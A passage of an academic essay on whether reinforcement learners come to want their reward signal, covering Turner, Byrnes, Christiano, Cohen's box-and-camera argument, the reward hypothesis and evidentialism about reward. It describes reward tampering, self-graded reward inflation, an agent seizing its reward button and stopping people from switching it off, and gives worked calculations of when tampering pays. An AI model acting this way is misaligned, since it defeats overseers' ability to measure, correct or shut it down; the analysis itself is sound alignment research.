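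Dreier's proposal makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent switches to rocks when it learns that the users want them. It might want rocks only as a means of giving the users what they want, or, like David, it might have acquired a new desire for rocks that no longer depends on the users. The two possibilities look the same until the users change their minds again or the agent learns that they never cared about rocks, so it would be wise to run the test more than once. Svavarsdóttir regards it as moral growth when a person who began by helping others because it was right comes to care about them directly. In a machine that is supposed to do what its users want, the same process could be a defect, because the users could no longer change the newly independent desires by changing their minds.

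Patrick has a machine counterpart too. A machine might know what its users want and have no inclination to do it, like the gridworld agent that wants a full register. An internalist can accept this, because internalism is about moral judgements, and a belief about what some users want is not one. Whether a sufficiently rational machine that made real moral judgements would be moved by them is a further question. Anyone who hopes that intelligent machines will behave well because they understand morality is relying on something like Smith's view.

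The arguments for the desire de dicto also support the intention objective. Haley's doctor can correct her diet because Haley wants what is healthy. The political leader has a reason to question her belief in equality because she wants to make the right decision. An agent that wants what its users want has a similar reason to check its beliefs about what they want. If training leaves a machine with particular desires that are slightly wrong, a standing desire to do what people want could lead it to correct them.

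But Lillehammer's complaint about the practicality requirement applies here as well. An agent that did whatever its users wanted would help them do terrible things if they wanted to. Copp's example of Dena suggests an obvious remedy, which is to combine a desire to do what people want with direct concern for their welfare. The example doesn't show what to do when these conflict, because Dena's desires never do. In Lillehammer's party case, the standing desire ought to win. But if someone judged that he morally ought to drown babies, we would much rather his direct concern for them won. I don't see a general rule in this literature for deciding between the two.

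Howard's non-specific reading fits the outcome objective closely. The agent wants a kind of outcome because it has a diamond in the goal area, and the rule rewards that kind of outcome for the same reason. An agent that wants a high number in its register is more like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only as long as honesty is profitable.

Zhang's argument is stronger against some objectives than others. Diamonds are not worth having just because a piece of software gives points for them, so an agent that cares about a high score from that software for its own sake would be a fetishist by Wallace's definition. An agent that cares about what people want is less clearly a fetishist. If I want the window open, my wanting it is itself a reason for someone to open it, not just a summary of other reasons.

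Other parts of the debate matter less for machines. Smith and his critics want to know which motives make a person good, and the derivative friend's cold kindness counts against him. Someone who uses a machine to move diamonds has little reason to care whether it does so warmly. She needs to know what it will do when something changes, and she might want it to have a motive that would be unattractive in a friend.

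The most important difference is that a machine may be able to change the standard it aims at, by editing its reward rule or influencing what its users want. A man who wants to do what is right can't make cruelty right, because rightness isn't stored anywhere he could edit it. He can at most deceive himself about what is right, and if he really wants to do what is right, he has a reason not to. The philosophers who defend the desire to do what is right, whatever it is, never had to worry that the person who has it might change the standard.

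## How reward changes a learner and what the learner comes to want

The learning algorithm's adjustments to a network's weights determine whether the trained network wants a high reward number or wants diamonds. An example small enough to work out by hand shows that these adjustments need not create anything in the network that refers to reward.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose an agent in the gridworld stands between a diamond and a rock, each two pushes away from the goal area. It picks one and pushes it twice. The first push earns nothing, the second earns +1 for the diamond or −1 for the rock, and then the episode ends.

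A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy directly. Let the policy have a single weight w, and let the agent choose the diamond with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the choice is a coin toss. After each episode an algorithm called REINFORCE changes the weight by

Δw = α × (R − b) × g.

Here R is the return, b is a baseline such as the average return so far, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The factor g is the rate at which the log probability of the chosen action rises with w. It equals 1 − p if the agent chose the diamond and −p if it chose the rock. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, train language models by the same method. A model writes a response and receives a number, and the algorithm subtracts a running average from that number and uses the difference to adjust the weights.

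If α = 1, b = 0 and the agent chooses the diamond, the weight changes by 1 × (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of choosing the diamond next time rises from 50% to 62%. If the agent chooses the rock instead, the weight changes by 1 × (−1 − 0) × (−0.5), which is also 0.5. The resulting policy is the same whether the agent received +1 or −1. The policy needn't reflect the size of the rewards either. If the rule gave 7 for the diamond and 5 for the rock, and the baseline was 6, both updates would be the same.

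So the reward is a multiplier in the update and has no other role. This policy does not take reward as an input and has no part that could represent it. A large network might have such a part, but the algorithm doesn't require one.

A temporal-difference algorithm learns to predict reward instead. It keeps an estimate V of the return to expect from each situation, and after every push it calculates an error:

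error = reward + V(next situation) − V(present situation).

It then adds a fraction of the error, here one half, to V(present situation). Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the agent pushes the diamond in three episodes in a row.

| Episode | Error at first push | V(start) afterwards | Error at second push | V(diamond at edge) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
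| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

In the first episode, the estimated value rises only for the situation just before the reward. In the second, some of that value passes back to the start. If the agent keeps pushing the diamond, both estimates approach 1, the errors shrink towards zero, and the estimates stop changing.

This agent's V refers to reward, since it is a forecast of reward. But an agent that chooses by comparing forecasts moves towards situations that have preceded reward, such as a diamond at the edge of the goal area. If we add a switch that writes 100 into the register and ends the episode, an agent that has never pressed the switch estimates its value at 0 and pushes the diamond. If it presses the switch once by accident, the estimate rises to 50, which is higher than its estimate for the diamond, so it then chooses the switch.

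### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner draws a general conclusion from how these updates work. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward at all.

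Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. Turner also argues that reward should be understood as a schedule that strengthens some of the learner's computations and weakens others, not as a measure of how good an outcome is.

His main argument for the first claim is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Suppose you go for pizza with friends after work, and the first bite triggers reward in your brain. Your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", it would strengthen that thought too, and you would become a little more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake. But reward doesn't automatically create such thoughts,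 which have to occur before it can strengthen them.

Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people and suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the robot's habits of noticing trash, picking it up and putting it away. The robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history gives it a reason to want that.

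Some algorithms have been proved to converge on the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict Turner, but he replies that these proofs assume a thoroughness that real learners lack. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates a table with an entry for every state, so a large reward anywhere eventually raises the value of every state that leads to it. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, such an agent ends up travelling there to take it. But a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real learner may never sample the reward that would change it, like the gridworld agent that never pressed the switch.

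Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people do not mainly care about spreading their genes. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes along with it. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

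Finally, an agent that already cares about putting trash away has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about. But as Quintin Pope remarked to Turner, the agent would probably still want to control the button, to stop other people from changing its values.

Turner allows some exceptions. He expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary desires for reward, as many people seem to, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize its reward. He also suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, most people would therefore be reward optimizers about pizza. Turner thinks pleasure and the reward signal are probably different, but the example suggests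 that a learner could prefer reward to one of its tasks without reward being its main concern.

### An agent that wanted neither the coin nor the reward

An experiment from 2021 and 2022 illustrates Turner's point about red things. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The agent got its reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Højmark and colleagues give this as a famous example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

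None of the four objectives fits this agent. It would have gone to the coin if it had wanted the coin, whatever the rule favoured, a high number, or whatever the designers intended. During training, running to the right earned as much as pursuing any of these, so the updates could strengthen that behaviour just as well. The phrase "wants the thing that training rewarded" could therefore refer to at least three things: the coin, the number, or the right-hand end of the level. Only wanting to reach the right-hand end predicts what the agent did.

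The agent may not have wanted to reach the end of the level either. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a test psychologists use for such cases. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it had the goal of finding water. If it keeps going there, its behaviour looks like a habit. Moving the coin is much the same test, and it shows that the agent did not have the goal of getting the coin. Finding out whether it had the goal of reaching the end or only a habit of running right would require another test, such as a level that ends on the left.

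### Learners that plan

Turner's essay is mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the designers do not build in a model for planning. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes considers agents whose designers do build one in. These agents choose actions by looking ahead with a learned world model and value function, which is roughly how Byrnes believes the human brain works. Such an agent can observe the reward rule's output only for situations that actually happen, not for ones it imagines.

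Byrnes divides the system into two parts. The first has desires about things in its model of the world and makes plans to satisfy them. The second is an updating procedure that contains no knowledge of the world. Whenever the reward differs from what the value function predicted, this procedure adjusts the desirability of whatever the first part was thinking about, or of whatever else the procedure's simple rules pick out. The first part therefore comes to want certain things in its world model, and these are generally not the reward signal.

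Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which is caring about nothing else. He thinks that nearly everyone has at most the weak drive, and expects the updating procedure to produce something similar in machines, because credit goes to food, friendship and many other things as well as to the signal. He gives two reasons why the signal often gets less credit than one might expect:

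- Timing. If credit goes mainly to things that happen slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal itself arrives too late.
- "Finders keepers". Once some concept predicts the reward accurately, there are no more errors, so a concept that comes along later gets no credit. A child learns that sweets predict a certain reward. Years later she learns that activity in certain neurons predicts it equally well, but this doesn't make her want the neural activity.

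The table above shows both effects. The diamond at the edge gains value first because it comes just before the reward. As its value approaches 1, the errors shrink toward zero, so if the agent then discovers the register, there is almost no error left to make the register attractive.

On this account, an agent tends to want conspicuous things in the world that usually came just before reward. This can still cause problems. Suppose an agent is rewarded whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and may take control of it, but it won't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button. Byrnes doesn't recommend controlling a robot with a literal reward button, though he doesn't think the robot would inevitably grab it.

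Critics find this too delicate, because an agent that understands buttons also understands wires, and with a little more insight it might start to care about the wire or whatever the wire leads to. Jacob Cannell raised a similar objection to Turner: an agent that can predict how future updates will change it can presumably predict future reward too, and any sensible agent would then pursue that reward. Byrnes answers that an agent evaluates the plan of short-circuiting the wire with the values it has now, before the change, just as people can understand how an addictive drug works without wanting to take it. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent's present values already favour the button over the wire. Pressing the button and sending current down the wire went together throughout training, so the rewards alone can't have determined which one the agent values. That must depend on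 timing, finders keepers and the agent's prior concepts.

### Whether training favours thoughts about reward

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that a policy of choosing actions expected to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, should therefore select the reward-seeking policy over time.

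Suppose that an agent can reach the same choice through either of two thoughts, "diamonds belong in the goal area" or "the rule gives points for diamonds", and that one weight controls how often each occurs. If both thoughts always lead to a reward of 1 and the baseline is 1, every update under the policy-gradient formula is zero, so training favours neither thought.

But suppose that in one episode in twenty the rule gives its point for a glass bead instead of the diamond, and that an agent thinking about the rule can tell when this will happen. The thought about diamonds now earns 0.95 on average, and the thought about the rule earns 1. When the two are equally likely, the average update towards the thought about the rule is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Ignoring chance fluctuations, repeated updates raise that thought's probability from 50% to 90% in about 270 episodes.

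Byrnes replied to Christiano that exploration is incomplete. If finishing the task and getting reward always go together in an agent's first few examples, it may come to like one, the other or both. If it mostly comes to like finishing the task, and is clever enough to understand its own training, it might deliberately avoid situations that would change what it likes. Christiano thought this could work only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which would be an extremely strong condition. Byrnes disagreed, because other pressures in training, such as penalties for complicated solutions, can favour a policy that scores slightly less. However, Byrnes would have softened Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try".

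The calculation also assumes that the agent has the thought about the rule. In 2022 Turner argued that it mostly wouldn't, because for reward to become an agent's main goal, the agent would have to think about reward early in training, when it knows nothing about it. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. When asked why an early agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", Turner asked why it wouldn't think the same about the colour of the walls, implying that it would have no more reason to think about reward.

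By 2025 Turner had withdrawn this argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already learned from text what reward is and that some AI systems are described as wanting it. A thought about reward may therefore be present from the first episode, and training could strengthen it. This is one of three reasons Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. The second is that models may learn the stereotype that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and then act accordingly. The third is that it would probably be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still believes that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

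### Two predictions

Turner has turned this belief into two predictions with public resolution criteria. The first resolves "yes" if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication demonstrates a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between a higher reward signal without the task and the task without a higher signal, it chooses the signal more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
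2. This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on demonstrations of reward maximisation.
3. The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or a stored value, or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, resolves "yes" if the first does and researchers can also rule out, in at least one of three ways, that the model was imitating misbehaving AI systems it had read about. They could find the same behaviour in a model that had never seen text about AI, show that it persists after they reliably remove the stereotype of misbehaving AI, or credibly trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

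These conditions are narrower than the 2022 definition. An agent with the rule objective brings rocks when the rule mistakenly favours them. This makes it look like a reward optimizer by the original definition, but it fails the third condition because it leaves the signal alone. A language model that writes the expected test answers into its code also fails the third condition. Turner classes this behaviour as specification gaming and says the original argument was never about it. That is a fair reading of the 2022 essay, since its first claim did concern the reward signal, but the essay's opening definition suggested a broader one.

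Neither prediction had clearly resolved by December 2026. Africa and Ting's experiment comes fairly close to the first. They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grades as its reward. When Llama summarised articles this way, its reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In a third condition, the models still graded themselves but the grades did not affect the reward. Their summary grades still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence.

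This meets the second condition and arguably the third, since the model controls the measurement directly. It doesn't meet the first, because the models never had to choose between a high grade and a good answer. A model could give the right answer and still award itself full marks, and Mistral came close to this in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The result fits the policy gradient formula well, since high grades led to reward and the algorithm then made them more probable. We learn little from it about what the models would give up for a high grade.

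*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) comes closer to such a choice. The agents had an internal signal representing the relief of a need, and could refill it themselves. They learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method that Turner's essay mentions by name. In both tasks, the agents finished their episodes with the need relieved and the task unsolved, although solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. The agents did worse with the signal than without it, but a modest penalty for each refill got them solving the task again.

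The agents passed up the optimal policy, so they weren't maximising reward. They took the signal and ignored the task, which at first seems to count against Turner, but they settled for an easy behaviour that training had strengthened, much as Turner would expect. Two tasks are also not a diverse range, and the agents could have earned more reward by solving the task, so they weren't choosing between reward and the task.

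The evidence on larger models is indirect. Højmark and colleagues found that continued training made a language model more inclined to side with its grader, but their measure covers both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, and siding with a grader isn't tampering. To support his view, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that could rewrite its reward function almost never did. He also warns against relying on what models write when they reason. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it may also be repeating how people write about AI or using "reward" to mean doing well.

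### Reward as the goal of the agent

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto take a different view in their standard textbook, where they write that an agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Sutton also proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

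Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what goals must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then ask when some reward, calculated only from the latest step, would rank histories in the same order. The answer is that the preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four of them are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

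- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a goal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, is new. It requires that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor γ, which depends only on that step and can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. When all five hold, one can write the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h as

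u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. Some goals fail the test. Abel and colleagues mention values such as happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. Someone who neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them violates completeness, and no reward function can represent that.

The theorem is about which goals a reward can express, not what training on that reward produces. Bowling and colleagues consider both an agent's own goals and the goals a designer wants a separate agent to pursue. In the second case, the reward can express the designer's goal perfectly while the agent learns to run to the right. So the reward hypothesis and Turner's first claim could both be true.

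### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare rewards to words. The numbers are the syntax of a language for goals, and rules such as "add them up over time" combine them into larger expressions, whose meaning is a preference between policies. In the gridworld example, rewards of 7 and 5 mean the same as +1 and −1, because each episode contains exactly one rewarded push and both pairs rank the diamond policy above the rock policy. If the agent could lengthen an episode to collect more rewards, adding 6 to each might change the ranking. De Font Reaulx defends a related view, that reward signals are evidence about value.

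Reward is limited in what it can express. Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite environment of the relevant kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward based only on the most recent experience can express. For example, suppose an agent passes through two rooms, pushes a block left or right in each, and then stops. The user wants both blocks pushed the same way, in either direction. In the first room, pushing left earns a and pushing right earns b. In the second, left earns c and right earns d. The matching policies earn a + c and b + d, and the others earn a + d and b + c. To express the user's preference, the reward must give each matching policy more than either of the others. This is impossible because the two matching policies have the same combined reward as the other two, a + b + c + d.

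Different rewards can also have the same meaning. In *reward shaping*, designers add rewards to encourage progress. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours, and rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. If she doesn't also penalise herself for slower runs, she could collect rewards for ever by slowing down and speeding up again. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that added rewards preserve the best policy if each is the difference between the scores of two successive states, so that gains and losses cancel. For example, the designer could add 0.5 for the first push of the diamond and subtract 0.5 from the reward for the second, which keeps the total at 1 and the meaning the same.

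Turner's essay also mentions shaping, as a counterexample to the idea that reward represents what someone ultimately wants. Abel and Ho can agree that no single reward value represents this, but add that the whole pattern of rewards still ranks the policies. Shaping does change the course of learning, however. With a reward of 0.5 for each push, V(start) reaches 0.25 after one episode instead of two, because the first push is now rewarded directly. A learner that followed every path to the end would reach the best policy with or without shaping. Real learners stop early, so two reward functions with the same meaning may leave them with different desires. The meaning Abel and Ho describe is a property of the reward function, and we can't simply infer the learner's objective from it.

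### Disagreements about words and about fact

Part of the dispute over Turner's essay is about the word "objective". Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how a trained system's objective can differ from the one used to train it, thought that paper already contained Turner's main point. In his view, a reward function can be an objective function even if it only strengthens existing computations and doesn't encode the trained model's goal. Turner would rather not use the word. The two agree about what happens to the weights, so no experiment could settle their disagreement over the word.

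"Agent" is ambiguous too. Byrnes calls the planning part and the updating procedure together a reward-maximising agent, but denies that the planning part usually wants reward. Sutton and Barto's sentence is easier to accept if "agent" means the combination. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that reinforcement learning "maximizes reward" regardless of which part of the reward the gains come from. In its example, a model gets points for correct answers and for putting answers in a box. When the problems are too hard, the model learns to box its answers perfectly while almost all of them stay wrong. "Maximizes reward" describes this training process well, and it's compatible with the model never having thought about reward.

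The word "reward" causes the most confusion. Many people who say a model wants reward mean that it wants whatever would score highly under a rule nobody has tampered with, which is the rule objective, while Turner's predictions are about the signal objective. A model that cheats on its tests supports the claim that models want reward in the first sense, but it doesn't refute Turner's predictions.

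The factual disagreement is about what training strengthens when thoughts about the task and thoughts about reward are both available. Lukas Finnveden suggested, in the same discussion, that the answer depends on when the two favor different actions. If they almost always agree, except in rare situations where the agent could seize the reward, the agent might learn to care about the task and never try pursuing reward instead. That is much less plausible if they constantly differ in small ways. When human raters supply the reward, for example, a model can nearly always do slightly better by considering what the raters will like. In the bead calculation, a difference of one episode in twenty was enough.

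## Why a record of rewards cannot show what the reward stands for

An agent that understands something of its situation can do more than repeat what earned reward in the past. It can try to infer where reward comes from, using every reward it has received as evidence. But whenever it did something good, it also received a high number, so its whole history fits equally well with the reward being for the good outcome or for the number itself. More rewards of the same kind won't tell it which explanation is right.

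### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent which infers its goal from what it observes can never distinguish the reward it receives from whatever the reward is supposed to report. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may infer that they liked the reward being sent, and nothing it could observe would prove it wrong. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described the result as a dangerous incentive to gain power to control one's own reward.

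Michael Cohen explains the argument with a magic box in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, so nobody has to worry about measuring the wrong thing. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two models of the world fit everything the agent has seen:

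- The distal model: reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal model: reward equals the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near it. An agent that acts on the distal model tries to improve the world, because only that changes the number on the box. An agent that acts on the proximal model pursues an objective very close to the signal objective.

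The agent can test the distal model by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the agent receives a reward of 1, then reward doesn't always equal the number on the box. The same test can't count against the proximal model, because the camera did record a 1. A further test might show that reward depends on the wire behind the camera instead of the camera itself, but then the agent would only be attending to something closer to its own memory and further from the world.

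Cohen's argument from here to disaster needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming bias towards the distal model before it looks at the evidence.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
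5. If an agent has a wide enough range of actions, some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent holds up the paper. The other two explain why this might harm everyone. An agent that tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible has to stop people from removing the paper or switching the agent off. Cohen thinks it would use all the energy it could obtain to protect its reward, including energy that people would want for growing food.

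Cohen describes cases where the assumptions fail. A chess program violates the third, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the fourth, because an experiment would use up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second. It considers many models that fit its past observations, judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst, and asks a human mentor to act whenever all its options look bad. The fifth might fail for an agent sealed in a room with its operator, if it cared only about rewards received before the operator left.

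Turner's account of reward conflicts with the first assumption, since a policy can learn from reward without forming any hypothesis about it. Byrnes's account conflicts with the third assumption, because if credit goes to whichever concept predicts reward first, an agent may become strongly attached to the box before it has thought about the camera.

Cohen replies to this kind of criticism with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to learn during play what each game requires, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. The agent could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. Cohen thinks "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same chess program. He prefers the first description because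 it shows that the good result depends on a very strong bias, which a designer would have to create or at least check for.

Designers might try to create the bias by holding up misleading pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. But they need some way to tell it, perhaps by pressing a button, and the proximal model can still fit if it defines reward as what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Each correction makes the proximal model a little more complicated, so enough of them might lead the agent to ignore that model. Cohen would like people to investigate this, though he doesn't claim it would work.

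The video game example shows that a capable agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that the agent will come to want the evidence. Someone learning a new board game studies the score to find out how to play, but usually doesn't want to alter the score sheet. Whether an artificial agent would be like this person depends on what it takes the reward to be.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left. Honest work earns 0.5 a step and a tampered signal reads 1. The agent can't work while it tampers. It gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the signal is what counts and 0.9 to the hypothesis that the work is what counts. Each step is then worth the following:

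| | The signal counts (0.1) | The work counts (0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tampering | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the agent can't learn anything more, it should work. But it might be able to run a test, which costs 1 unit.

First, suppose the agent's target is the reward it actually receives. "The signal counts" is then a prediction that the agent will receive whatever number it puts in front of the camera, and one test can settle whether this is true. If it is, the agent tampers for the remaining time and gains 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 compared with working; otherwise, it goes back to work. The expected gain is 0.1 × 500 = 50, or 49 after subtracting the 1 lost by testing.

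This agent should run the test even if it thinks tampering will probably fail, because the test is worthwhile as long as the chance of success exceeds 1 in 500. Only a very strong bias would prevent it, in line with the third assumption. With fewer than 20 steps left, the expected gain is less than 1 and the test is no longer worthwhile, which is why Cohen expects short-sighted agents to be safer.

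Now let the agent treat reward as evidence of a hidden value. The same two hypotheses become claims about what that value is. If the agent holds up the paper and receives a 1, it learns that the paper fooled the camera. It expected this on either hypothesis. By Bayes's rule the probability that the signal counts is now

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1,

exactly what it was before. No test of this kind settles the matter, so the agent has no reason to pay for one. It tampers only if the probability that the signal counts is already above one half, since that is when tampering beats the 0.5 from honest work.

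The two agents have the same beliefs and options, but only one will hold up the sheet of paper. The abstract of Cohen et al. describes an agent that observes information about its goal, which sounds like the agent that treats reward as evidence. But the sheet-of-paper test in the interview works as described only for an agent that wants to predict and maximise the number it receives. An agent that treats reward as evidence still can't rule out the proximal model, but what it does about this depends on its prior beliefs.

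The threshold of one half also depends on the numbers chosen. Tampering has the higher expected value when the probability of the signal hypothesis exceeds the value of honest work divided by the value of a tampered signal. If the signal had no upper limit and the agent could make it read 100, the threshold would be 0.5/100, or 0.005, and an agent that gave the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.1 would tamper. Treating reward as evidence is therefore much safer if there is a limit to how good the agent thinks things could be.

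The agent might also be able to fix the signal at 1 and then go back to work. Each step is then worth 1 if the signal counts and 0.5 if the work counts, for an expected value of 0.55. Over 1,000 steps the agent gains 50 without testing anything. But it no longer receives accurate feedback about its work, and if the work deteriorates until it is worth less than about 0.44 a step, the agent would have done better to leave the signal alone. An agent with nothing more to learn would have little reason not to tamper.

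### Reward as evidence of value

Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends the evidential view in detail in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026. De Font-Reaulx asks what in a human or animal mind corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is supposed to drive learning, so it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. It is also supposed to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get.

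If reward is the innate signal that food or sex produces, people pursue science and love only as a means to more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. But people see compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can sometimes resist it when they think about it. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, we need to explain how people acquired those goals. The natural explanation seems to be learning, though learning already requires a target.

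Evidentialism gives the two jobs to different things. The reward signal is evidence, and the target is a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. The model changes the standard Markov decision process as follows:

- A hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.
- After each step the agent receives an observation o, with probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ). The reward signal is one such observation.
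- The agent updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes's rule, and chooses actions for their expected basic value.

The standard model is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent knows this. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal with light on the retina. The eye uses the light to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Evidence about value can also come from sources other than the signal. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though she hasn't tasted it yet.

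A related formal proposal, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, also drops the assumption that agents perceive their reward. Its agents can estimate the reward at a given moment only by running an experiment. The experiment may require a sacrifice, which an agent might be willing to make to get good feedback.

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind does not tamper with its reward signal, because tampering would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. Once the agent knows where such a signal came from, it can disregard the signal, as people do with an optical illusion. The calculation above gives this claim limited support, since the agent learned nothing from a signal it had produced itself.

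But the claim assumes that the signal is misleading, which Cohen's agent doesn't know. The state s can include the agent's own memory register. The model doesn't rule out a θ for which a high number in that register is the basic value, and for an agent with that θ, a manufactured signal isn't misleading. De Font-Reaulx allows basic value to be almost anything that regulates motivation. An agent that pursued its own register would be no stranger than his example of Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose psychology we could explain even if nothing in the world were holy.

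Evidentialism removes the reason for testing, but it doesn't remove the proximal model. If the designers give the register hypothesis a low enough probability and limit the possible value, the agent will usually leave the signal alone. Otherwise a perfectly rational evidentialist will tamper with it. The agent wants, de dicto, whatever has basic value, so we can predict little about its behaviour until we know what it thinks has basic value.

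The evidence must also be about something the agent can't change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process uninfluenceable when the agent's actions have no effect on which reward function is correct, and compares this to Bayesian updating. The agent's actions can still affect what it learns, but it can't manipulate the answer. In one of the paper's examples of a less safe process, an algorithm is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

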